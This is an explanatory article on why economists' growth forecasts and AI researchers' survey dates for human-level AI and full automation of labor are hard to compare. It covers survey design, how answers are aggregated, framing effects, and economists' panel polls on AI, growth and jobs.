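# Economists' and AI researchers' forecasts of when AI will transform the economy

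## What the two groups are asked, and why their answers are hard to compare

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy come mostly from economists and AI researchers, who rarely answer the same surveys. Economists forecast growth, productivity and employment, while AI researchers forecast when machines will reach a given level of ability.

The two groups' answers seem to contradict each other. AI researchers think it as likely as not that by 2042 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the newest survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Yet in the survey of economists reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the median respondent expected the US economy to grow about 2.5% a year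 in the late 2040s, the same rate as up to 2030 and close to the present pace.

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, a research note for the AI company Anthropic, ask where disagreement of this kind comes from. People may differ about how fast AI will improve or about how its abilities turn into economic change. The two professions may also have answered different questions, and this possibility has to be considered first.

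### What would count as a transformation

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation, and "growth" here means growth in real GDP. Because growth compounds, modest differences in the yearly rate become large differences in output within a generation. An economy growing at a rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

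| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 25 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 | 1.9 |
| 3.5% | 20 | 2.4 |
| 7.5% | 9.6 | 6.1 |
| 30% | 2.6 | about 700 |

A *transformative economic impact* is a sharp change in economic growth or in work, on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The definition includes work because an economy could in principle keep growing at an ordinary rate while most people no longer had jobs. Writers on the subject set different thresholds, so the term is vague unless they give a number.

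*Explosive growth* is a narrower term for annual output growth of about 30%, around ten times today's rate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) counts growth as explosive in any year when inflation-adjusted world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. The comparison with the earlier peak excludes recoveries from disaster. If output fell from 100 to 70 and then rose to 91 the next year, that 30% growth would not count as explosive. Karger and colleagues compare their respondents' forecasts with the same 30% mark, but for the United States rather than the world.

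The argument that a rich country could grow by 30% a year rests on the role of labor. An ordinary economy can invest its output in more machines and buildings but not in more people, and the shortage of people limits what further investment achieves. If AI systems can stand in for workers, the economy can invest in those too, and the extra output can fund still more of them. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's simpler models, output grows by more than 30% a year even without any improvement in technology, provided that an AI system that does one worker's job costs about $15,000 and the economy saves at least a fifth of its income. The model assumes that AI can replace the average worker. Erdil and Besiroglu separately discuss regulation and scarce inputs such as land and energy, which could slow growth, and they warn against high confidence in the outcome.

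The AI researchers' date matters to economists because machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people are the kind of input that the growth models need.

Economists who answer surveys usually forecast two other quantities. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that more capital and labor do not explain. If a firm's workforce and equipment both grow by 1% and its output grows by 2%, its TFP has risen by about 1%. Better technology is the usual explanation, though better organization would have the same effect. The *labor force participation rate* is the share of the adult population that works or is looking for work. It falls when people lose their jobs and stop looking for new ones. This makes it a better gauge of lasting displacement than the unemployment rate, which counts only people who are still looking.

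### A number for a year, or a year for an event

Researchers generally give economists a date and ask them to forecast a quantity. Karger and colleagues, for example, asked for the annualized change in US real GDP from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, and from the start of 2045 to the start of 2050. An annualized change is the constant yearly rate that would produce the same total change. An economy that grows 2.5% one year and 2.9% the next grows 5.47% in total, or about 2.70% a year. For the earlier period, the formula is (GDP in 2030 / GDP in 2025)^(1/5) − 1.

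An average of this kind depends on when a boom arrives as well as on how big it is. Four years at 2.5% followed by a single year at 30% come out as 7.5% a year. A boom that starts in 2031 leaves no trace in the answer for 2030. An explosive boom that ran from 2032 to 2044 and then died down would fall between the two windows altogether, although it would leave the country many times richer. (This last sequence is far-fetched. It does bring out that a growth rate measures how fast an economy is moving at the time, and not how far it has come.)

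AI researchers are asked when a specified event will become feasible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey. Its main event was "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

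People given fixed years and asked for probabilities provide answers that imply systematically later dates than people given fixed probabilities and asked for years. Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question produces more accurate answers, so they weight the two equally.

A date produced by this procedure leaves a 50% chance that the event happens later, perhaps much later. Turning it into a forecast of growth in 2045–2050 would require the probability that machines cross the threshold early enough to affect growth in those years, an estimate of how long businesses take to put them to work, and a model of how their use affects output. AI researchers have supplied only the probability, so anyone comparing the two groups' forecasts has to guess the rest.

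The two groups also worked under different assumptions. An *unconditional forecast* is what a respondent expects all things considered, including the chance of wars, recessions and political upheavals. A *conditional forecast* is what the respondent expects if a stated assumption comes true. The economists' 2.5% is unconditional. The HLMI dates are conditional, because Grace and colleagues told their respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. A researcher who feared a war over the supply of computer chips would have had to ignore that fear when giving an HLMI date, while an economist with the same fear would have lowered their growth forecast. This widens the gap between the two sets of answers, though it is hard to tell by how much.

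### What machines could do, and what an economy produces

The definition of HLMI included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Grace and colleagues also told respondents to ignore aspects of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They counted narrower tasks in the same survey, such as folding laundry, as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for the task in less than a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to.

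HLMI could therefore arrive in a year when no employer had replaced anybody. GDP measures only what people and firms produce. *Diffusion*, the spread of a technology into use, comes between the two. Anton Korinek, an economist who heads Anthropic's work on the economics of transformative AI, said in an interview for NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that an AI that can do amazing things will have no economic impact if nobody uses it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told NPR that he expects the technology to improve very fast but to enter the economy more slowly than people think. Somebody with Clark's views could consistently forecast an early date for HLMI and modest GDP growth.

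The distinction between feasibility and use removes some of the contradiction, but the gap between the two is shorter for HLMI than for most inventions because the definition of HLMI includes cost. A machine that works better than an employee and costs less gives the employer and its competitors a reason to buy it. A person who accepts both 2042 and 2.5% must therefore also believe that firms will take many years to reorganize around such machines, that governments will restrict them, or that energy or some other input will limit output even when labor is abundant. An AI researcher can answer the HLMI question without having a view on any of these economic questions.

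A smaller difficulty is how growth is measured. Erdil and Besiroglu count growth as explosive only if it appears in official statistics that include new kinds of products and are compiled under conditions at least as good as those in today's leading economies. Economists who forecast GDP are also predicting an official figure, which could miss some of AI's effect on daily life if the effect comes through goods that statisticians are slow to count.

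### Who answers

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at six leading venues for AI research, including the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. The sample covers the academic field well, but Portfolio notes that it probably under-represents staff of the companies that build the most advanced systems, because those companies publish less and less at these venues. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that influence how AI develops. Those factors include most of what economists study.

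Karger and colleagues drew their economists from people who publish on AI, growth or technological change, speakers at conferences on AI and the economy, members of leading economics departments, and a list of prominent names. These economists know the history of electrification and the personal computer, but many have no special knowledge of what AI systems will be able to do in 2035. Karger and colleagues also surveyed a group they call "AI experts", made up of 27 staff of AI companies and 25 researchers who work on AI policy. This group differs from the researchers whom AI Impacts surveys, so its answers cannot be used in place of theirs.

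The two groups also answered at different times. The researchers behind the 2042 date answered in December 2024. The economists answered between October 2025 and February 2026, so they had seen roughly another year of AI progress.

### How a median can hide a boom

Even if all of these mismatches disappeared, two people answering the same growth question on the same day could give nearly the same number while holding very different views about AI, because surveys usually report a median.

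A forecaster whose 90th percentile for growth is 4% sees a 90% chance that growth will be 4% or lower. The *median* is the 50th percentile, with even odds on either side. The *mean* is the average of all possible values, weighted by their probability.

A hypothetical economist expects no AI boom. Her median forecast for average growth over a five-year period is 2.5%, with a 10% chance of less than 1.0% and a 10% chance of more than 4.0%, and her forecast follows a bell curve. A colleague makes the same forecast for the case without a boom, but he also sees a 14% chance of an AI boom that would triple growth to 7.5%, with the same spread around that figure.

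His mean is 0.86 × 2.5% + 0.14 × 7.5% = 3.2%. His median is the growth rate with half of the total probability below it. Nearly all of that half comes from the futures without a boom, which carry 86% of the probability, so the median is the point with 0.50 / 0.86, or 58%, of the ordinary bell curve below it, which is 2.7%. His 90th percentile is much higher, at 6.8%, because the highest tenth of his possibilities falls inside the boom.

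| What the respondent believes about a boom | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boom | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 14% chance of growth around 7.5% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| 14% chance of growth around 30% | 2.7% | 6.4% | 29.3% |
| 5% chance of growth around 30% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 4.4% |

Rounded to the nearest half point, the median is 2.5% in all four cases. Making the boom explosive does not raise the median further, because the median depends on how likely the boom is and hardly at all on its size. The respondent in the last row sees a one-in-twenty chance of explosive growth, which most people would call an extraordinary belief, but looks only mildly optimistic, with a median of 2.6% and a 90th percentile of 4.4%.

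Pooling the answers can hide the boom a second time. For their main results, Karger and colleagues take the median of respondents' medians, so the group's figure would move very little if one economist in seven gave a median forecast of 30% growth. AI Impacts averages respondents' curves, so a minority with extreme views does shift its results. Two groups with the same median forecast of 2.5% may therefore hold quite different beliefs about the tail, the unlikely outcomes at the far end of the range. To detect that difference, researchers have to collect the high percentiles or, for a boom with less than a 10% chance, ask how probable it is and what growth would follow.

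## AI researchers' dates for human-level AI and full automation

The 2042 date for HLMI comes from the latest round of a survey that Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of the questions in the third round were identical to those in the first two, so readers can follow researchers' expectations over eight years. The survey also includes a second question about machines that outperform people at everything, worded in terms of occupations instead of tasks. In every round, the answers to this question have been more than half a century later than the answers about HLMI.

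### Who answers the survey

For the first two rounds, Grace invited authors from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. In 2022 she wrote to a random half of the people who had published there the year before, and 738 took part. Grace and colleagues added four more venues in 2023, found working email addresses for 18,459 authors and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. For the 2024 round, Portfolio gives 19,874 invitations and 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%. AI Impacts then removed respondents it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 for the analysis.

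A low response rate biases a survey's results only if the people who answer think differently from those who do not. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace says her team's 2023 invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress" so that neither enthusiasts nor worriers would have a special reason to open it. The team also offered each respondent $50, after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

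Grace and colleagues also compared the people who responded with those who did not. Most groups responded at similar rates, but researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a perfectly balanced sample would have given a slightly earlier date. People who work on AI safety may also be keener to take part. As a rough upper limit on their share, Grace uses the 10.3% of respondents who said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. All of these checks were done on the 2023 survey, and the lower response rate in 2024 leaves more room for bias.

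### Eight years of dates

The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

| Survey round | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | after 2121 | over 60 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The first three rows follow Grace and colleagues, who recalculated the 2022 figure for HLMI, which was originally 2059. The last row comes from Portfolio.

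The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait shrank only because time passed. The date then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. Over the whole series, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The new venues do not explain the 13-year shift, because the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample.

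Expectations about particular tasks moved much less. Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, and the expected dates moved one year earlier on average, though they moved later for 11 of the tasks. This is partly because respondents already expected most of these tasks within a decade, which left little room for earlier dates. Even so, ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' expectations about human-level AI and full automation more than their expectations about nearer-term tasks.

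The newest of these answers are nearly two years old, and opinion may have moved again since. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. It found that 22.3% thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. Cybernews's definition of AGI was less demanding than HLMI, requiring only that a system do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, with no condition about cost and no physical work. Even so, just over half of respondents thought AGI still required a fundamental breakthrough. A press poll of this size cannot extend the AI Impacts series, but it is a reason to doubt that 2042 still reflects researchers' views.

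### How three numbers become one date

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the raw answers from 2023. Among respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for the number of years, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%.

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points, giving a smooth curve that starts at zero today and rises towards certainty. A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can pass through two points exactly but usually not three. In the worst cases it matched two points and missed the last badly. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but their fitted curve reached 99.98% by then. When Adamczewski used a more flexible curve that fits all three points, the combined date barely changed.

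The averaging step matters far more. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that respondent *i* gives to HLMI by year *t*, the combined curve for *n* respondents is

*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) × [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)]

and the published date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%. Averaging the years instead would not work. Some respondents wrote "never", which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years, and as a result the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation is about 784,000 years.

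Averaging probabilities also gives odd results when opinion splits into camps. For full automation by 2080 or by 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. If 45% of researchers are sure that a milestone will have happened by some year and the other 55% are sure that it will not, the average is 45%, a probability that nobody holds. The 2116 date is therefore better read as the year by which roughly half of researchers are confident full automation will have happened than as a typical researcher's guess. Those who doubt it will happen also hold the average down long afterwards, so the combined curve for full automation does not reach 80% until 2843.

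Opinion about HLMI is less polarized but still varies widely. When asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of respondents gave answers from 7 to 50 years. Answers depend nearly as much on how the question is asked as on who answers it. In 2023, respondents asked how many years it would take to reach given probabilities gave a combined date of 2040, 17 years away, while those asked for the probability within given numbers of years gave 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

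These choices affect the forecast date more than whether it moved earlier or later between surveys. Even the 34-year answer in 2023 was shorter than the 37 years then remaining until the 2022 survey's combined date. The evidence that researchers moved their HLMI forecasts earlier is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they expect HLMI in 2047 or 2042.

### Why full automation comes so much later

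The second question is about full automation of labor, which arrives when every occupation is fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues gave the same instructions as for HLMI, including to consider feasibility, not adoption.

On a plain reading, full automation cannot come after HLMI. An occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation too. The probability of full automation by any given year should be at least as high as the probability of HLMI. The respondents' answers run the other way, and by a wide margin. Grace and colleagues put the questions to random subsets of the same sample (1,714 people for HLMI and 774 for full automation), so the gap does not come from asking two different kinds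 of researcher. These are the raw answers from 2023, as Adamczewski reports them:

| | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Mean probability within 10 years | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Mean probability within 20 years | 34.7% | 12.3% |
| Mean probability within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 54.6% | 24.7% |

A recent review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), cites the gap as an example of a framing effect, in which different wordings of one question draw different answers. But the review defines HLMI more loosely than Grace and colleagues did, as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Under that definition the gap would need little explanation, because machines could match a typical worker in most professions long before they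 beat every worker in all of them. The gap is puzzling because Grace and colleagues defined HLMI as machines doing every task better and at lower cost than human workers.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, and Portfolio reports that it was still unclear in the 2024 round. One of the possible explanations Grace and colleagues suggest is that only the HLMI question included the assumption of undisrupted science, so fear of a war or a collapse could have pushed back the dates for full automation.

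The raw answers make this hard to believe as the main cause. Suppose that the two milestones are really the same event and that a major disruption would rule it out. The 6.0% for full automation within ten years must then equal the 18.3% for HLMI multiplied by the chance of no disruption. That chance works out at 33%, so the average respondent would have to expect a major disruption of science within a decade with a probability of 67%. The same sum for twenty years gives 65%. It is very unlikely that AI researchers are so gloomy. Besides, the chance that a disaster has happened by a given year cannot fall as the year moves further away. (The calculation is rough, because it compares averages from two groups of people.)

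The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before the question about full automation, respondents estimated when machines would be able to take over four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common answer was computer and mathematical work, with 91 mentions, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. People who have just thought of the hardest case will probably base their date for full automation on it. Those who answered the HLMI question received no such prompt.

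Respondents may also have read "every task" loosely. In 2023 they put machines that could prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals 22 years away, and HLMI 24 years away. If they had pictured the human task that is hardest to automate, it would be strange to expect it only two years after one item on a list of 39. They may instead have pictured a very capable general system, without searching for the exceptions that the occupations question forced them to consider. AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents about full automation without the preceding questions.

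Grace and colleagues also suggest, from their trials of the questions, that people may assume occupations include physical work but tasks do not, and that they may think about adoption despite being told not to. An occupation involves employers, customers and often a licence, so it is difficult to imagine humans no longer working as surgeons without also imagining that hospitals have agreed to it.

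If respondents do slip into thinking about adoption, the 2098 date may partly reflect their guesses about how fast a technology spreads through the economy, a subject on which they have no special knowledge. That makes it hard to get economic dates from AI researchers, because the published answers don't show how much of the date comes from those guesses and how much from their judgment about the hardest jobs.

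The choice of question also affects how much economists and AI researchers seem to disagree. An even chance of HLMI by 2042 seems to contradict a forecast of 2.5% growth in the late 2040s, but an even chance of full automation by 2098 doesn't. In the 2023 round, the combined forecast gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and a 20% chance by 2051, and a median growth forecast doesn't show possibilities this unlikely. Adamczewski found evidence that the HLMI date has had far more publicity than the date for full automation, so the public picture of what AI researchers expect comes mostly from the question that produced the earlier date, even though the two questions ought to have the same answer.

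Adamczewski proposes pooling the two questions and using medians instead of averages. For the 2023 answers, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He has only moderate confidence in the pooling and very little in the switch to medians. If respondents thought the two questions were about different things, 2073 is not a forecast of either. He also recommends quoting a range of years instead of a single date, which is sound advice whichever method is right.

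### Asking for a share of tasks

Much of the trouble comes from the words "every" and "all", which make the date depend on whichever task or job is hardest to automate. An older survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), instead asked what share of the tasks people are currently paid to do could feasibly be taken over by machines. Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee conducted it in the summer of 2018 among people attending three AI conferences: ICML, IJCAI and a smaller meeting on human-level AI.

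The median respondent put the share at 21.5% at the time and expected it to reach 40% within five years and 60% within ten. The median forecasts gave an even chance of reaching 90% within 25 years (by 2043) and 99% within 50 years (by 2068). Respondents expected the step from 90% to 99% to take as long as the rise from 21.5% to 90%. The long wait expected for the last few tasks may help explain how a question that makes people think about the final occupation could produce a date in the next century.

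A share of paid tasks is also closer to what economists need, because an economy in which machines could do 90% of the work would already be very different from today's. But it still measures what machines could do, not what they are used to do. The forecasts are now mainly of historical interest because they predate ChatGPT. Attendees at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than those at the other two, so the results also depended on which conferences Gruetzemacher and his co-authors chose.

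### Faster technology after HLMI, and what it would mean for GDP

In its question closest to economics, AI Impacts asks respondents to assume that HLMI exists and estimate the chance that global technological progress then becomes dramatically faster (for example, ten times faster). In 2023 the median answer was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty years. The medians were the same in 2016 and 2022, even though researchers' forecasts of when HLMI will arrive have changed a good deal.

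The argument for such a speed-up is that machines able to do research would improve technology, including AI itself, and better AI would then do still more research. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about a strong version of this argument, in which the feedback makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent thought this version was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. Grace and colleagues conclude that the typical respondent does not expect a rapid acceleration overall but takes the possibility seriously.

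Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers broadly agreed that AI systems would progress from assistants to autonomous developers of AI, but disagreed about what would happen after that.

For an economist, the difficulty is that "technological progress" has no unit. The nearest measured quantity is TFP growth. In the standard way of accounting for growth,

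output growth = TFP growth + (capital's share of income × capital growth) + (labor's share of income × labor growth)

Suppose that TFP grows by 1% a year, capital earns a third of all income and the number of workers is constant. In the long run capital grows at the same rate as output, so output growth settles at 1% / (1 − 1/3), or 1.5% a year. If TFP growth rises tenfold, output growth settles at 15% a year, and the economy doubles in five years. That would count as transformative by almost any threshold, though it is only half the 30% rate that counts as explosive growth. Growth could be higher still if machines also replaced workers.

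The same answer is also compatible with ordinary growth. A respondent may have been thinking of scientific discoveries or computer chips, and progress there need not spread to haircuts or house-building. If technology improved ten times as fast in industries that make up a tenth of the economy, and at the old pace everywhere else, overall TFP growth would rise from 1% to only 1.9%. New inventions also have to go through manufacturing, clinical trials and planning approval before they add to output. Some of the most advanced technology may never go on sale. Of the 25 people whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use.

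The second period in the economists' survey begins in 2045, and the researchers' answers give a rough estimate of the chance of a speed-up by then. The researchers give HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 and a tenfold speed-up a 20% chance within two years of it, so the chance of both by 2045 is at least 10%. It is higher if HLMI comes early, because the speed-up then has longer to arrive. If that 50% is spread evenly over the years from 2025 to 2042, and the chance of a speed-up climbs steadily from 20% after two years to 80% after thirty, the chance of both by 2045 is about 20%. This estimate assumes that an early HLMI is as likely to speed up technology as a late one, and it combines answers from two rounds of the survey.

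A forecaster might accept that one-in-five chance, believe the speed-up would turn fully into GDP, and otherwise expect growth of around 2.5%, with the same ordinary uncertainty as the hypothetical economist described earlier. Their median growth forecast for the late 2040s would be about 2.9%.

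## What panels of economists say about AI, growth and jobs

Several organizations have polled economists about AI without including AI researchers. Economists agree or disagree with a statement in most of these polls and give a number in only a few. To compare their answers with the AI researchers' dates, readers have to work out how large an effect the economists had in mind and over what period.

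### Growth

The Clark Center for Global Markets at the University of Chicago's business school regularly polls more than 80 economists in two panels, one for the United States and one for Europe. Members respond to each statement on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "uncertain" in the middle, and rate their confidence in their answer from 1 to 10.

The late 2025 statement was that AI adoption would bring the US and Western Europe "a substantial increase in the growth rates of real per capita income" (income per person, adjusted for inflation) over the next ten years. In two 2023 polls, published as the Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth*, members considered a similarly worded statement about a later period. It was that the use of AI over the next ten years would substantially raise growth "over the subsequent two decades", or roughly 2033 to 2053.

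The table gives the answers weighted by confidence. The 2025 figures come from the Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, and the 2023 figures are calculated from the individual votes.

| Panel | Period of growth | Members who answered | Agree or strongly agree | Uncertain | Disagree or strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2023 | about 2033–2053 | 38 | 46% | 50% | 4% |
| Europe, 2023 | about 2033–2053 | 39 | 42% | 53% | 5% |
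| US, 2025 | next ten years | 45 | 46% | 47% | 8% |
| Europe, 2025 | next ten years | 42 | 44% | 50% | 6% |

The share of economists who agree never reaches half, but it is always at least five times the share who disagree. The few open sceptics mostly point to history. Nicholas Bloom of Stanford, who strongly disagreed in 2023, told the Clark Center that GDP growth had been slowing since the 1950s despite many amazing innovations, and that ten years was far too short for any big invention to change it.

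Another survey, from May 2023, did ask for a number. The Centre for Macroeconomics and the Centre for Economic Policy Research, two European research networks, polled their panel about global growth over the coming decade. Most members thought AI would probably raise growth to between 4% and 6% a year, compared with an average of 4% over the past few decades (Ilzetzki and Jain, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence and the Economy*). Because the range starts at the old average, it covers people who expected almost no boost as well as people who expected two extra percentage points. Two extra points a year for a decade would make the world economy 21% larger than it would otherwise have been, which is a large gain but far from explosive growth.

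The newest survey seems more optimistic. In October 2026 the Financial Times polled 94 economists in Asia, the United States and Europe. Búsqueda's *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA*, a Spanish version of the newspaper's article, reports that 54% expected many or nearly all G20 countries to see significant economic gains and productivity increases from AI over the next decade.

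That 54% measures how widely economists expect the gains to spread, and is weak evidence of how large they expect them to be. It would include a respondent who foresaw a noticeable but ordinary improvement in most of the G20, but not one who foresaw an enormous boom in the United States and China and nothing elsewhere. Unlike the Clark Center's academic panels, the sample includes economists who work for businesses. One of them, Jumana Saleheen of the asset manager Vanguard, expects countries that adopt AI without developing it to gain too, but later. According to Exame's *IA pode impulsionar economias do G20 além de EUA e China* (2026), 32 respondents warned that weak infrastructure could leave African countries behind.

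### How confidence changes the count

The Clark Center's main figures give more weight to members who are more confident:

weighted share of an answer = (sum of the confidence scores of members who chose it) / (sum of all confidence scores)

In the 2023 US poll, 18 members agreed, 19 were uncertain and one disagreed. Their confidence scores totaled 79, 87 and 7 respectively, so the weighted share for "agree" was 79/173, or 46%, compared with 47% when every member counts equally. The weighting usually makes little difference to large groups, but it can matter for a small one. In the European poll, Bloom's confidence score of 10 raised his side's share from 3% to 5%.

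Confidence scores are harder to interpret when an economist answers "uncertain". Caroline Hoxby of Stanford chose "uncertain" with a confidence of 10, and told the Clark Center, "I am confident that this is uncertain." Christian Leuz of the University of Chicago, on the European panel, agreed with the statement but scored his confidence at only 2 because he thought the increase could be anything within a wide range. Both thought the size of the effect was very hard to know, but under the Clark Center's formula this belief gave Hoxby's "uncertain" more weight and Leuz's "agree" less. Without Hoxby's vote, "agree" would have beaten "uncertain" on the US panel by 79 to 77.

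### What "substantial" leaves open

Since September 2022 the Clark Center has used a standard definition of "substantial", under which an effect must be "large enough that it would make a difference that matters for the behavior involved" (*US Economic Experts Panel*). This works for a question about whether a fuel tax changes how much people drive, but is much less helpful for the growth rate of a whole economy, where no particular behavior is involved.

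The table shows how different boosts from AI would change income per person over ten years, assuming it would grow by 1.5% a year without AI.

| Extra growth from AI (percentage points a year) | Income per person after ten years (today = 100) | Gain compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 116 | |
| 0.3 | 120 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 122 | 5% |
| 1.3 | 132 | 14% |
| 3 | 155 | 34% |

An economist could reasonably call even the 0.3-point boost substantial, because economists regard a recent fall of the same size as part of a serious long-term decline. World Bank figures that Búsqueda cites show global productivity growth falling from 1.4% a year in the 2000s to 1.1% in the 2010s. But an economist who expected 3 extra points, or even explosive growth, would also agree with the statement. "Strongly agree" records how firmly someone accepts the statement, not how much growth they expect.

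The few figures that panelists gave in 2025 were near the lower end of the table. Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute agreed with the statement and told the Clark Center that AI had a better than even chance of adding at least 0.5 points to productivity growth. Ricardo Reis of the London School of Economics gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3 points and called it significant. Antonio Fatás of the business school INSEAD also expected higher growth, but described the increase as "not that large". He and Blanchard may have expected similar increases and differed only in how they described them.

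The median growth forecast among the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed is 2.5%, half a point above the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically project for the medium run. A median respondent who credited AI with that half point could agree that AI will raise growth substantially without expecting anything close to a transformation.

Members also have to decide what baseline to compare growth with. John Vickers of Oxford, who agreed with the statement in 2023, told the Clark Center that he was comparing growth with a world without AI. Jan Eeckhout of UPF Barcelona also agreed with the statement under that reading, but was uncertain whether growth would be faster than in past decades. The two readings can lead to opposite answers. If growth would otherwise slow from 1.5% to 1.0%, and AI adds half a percentage point, growth is 50% higher than it would have been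 without AI but no higher than before.

"Uncertain" covers an even wider range of opinion. In the 2023 US poll, Eric Maskin of Harvard thought AI would most likely lead to a very substantial increase in growth eventually, but he chose "uncertain" because this might take longer than ten years. Richard Thaler of the University of Chicago also chose it, commenting, "Seems unlikely but who knows?" An economist who sees a small chance of an enormous boom could choose it too, and would be indistinguishable from Thaler in the published totals.

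In a second question in 2023, the Clark Center asked whether AI's impact on growth would be substantially bigger than the internet's had been over the previous two decades. Of the 38 US members, 8 agreed, 25 were uncertain and 5 disagreed. Among the 18 who expected AI to increase growth substantially, 5 thought its impact would be substantially bigger than the internet's. So for many of the other 13, a "substantial increase" did not mean a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

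Comparing AI with the internet is an unreliable way to gauge its effect on growth, because economists still dispute how much the internet contributed. A bigger impact could also be harmful. Daron Acemoglu of MIT agreed that AI's impact would be bigger than the internet's, but said that AI in its present direction might slow growth in many emerging economies.

Two surveys from the summer of 2026 suggest that the choice of adjective affects the results. In August the World Economic Forum polled chief economists, and Gulf News' *WEF survey* reports that 69% expected AI to deliver "meaningful productivity gains" within twelve months. A smaller share in the other survey expected "substantial" gains within ten years. It would be odd for more economists to expect large gains within a year than within ten, so "meaningful" probably describes a much smaller effect than "substantial", although the two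 samples also differ.

In July the job-search company Indeed surveyed 120 economists and other experts. Nearly everyone who answered the question on productivity expected AI to raise it over the next three years, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, but 70% expected only a modest-to-moderate boost and 4% a transformative one. Asking how large the effect will be is more informative than asking whether respondents agree there will be one, though the answers would be more useful if each label had a number attached.

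### Jobs

Economists are less certain about AI's effect on unemployment than about its effect on growth. The Clark Center asked its US panel whether the use of AI over the next ten years would lead to "a substantial increase in the unemployment rates in advanced countries". Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) dates the poll to May 2026. 41 of the 45 members answered. According to the Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?*, almost two-thirds were uncertain, 23% disagreed, 2% strongly disagreed and 9% agreed. These shares are also weighted by confidence.

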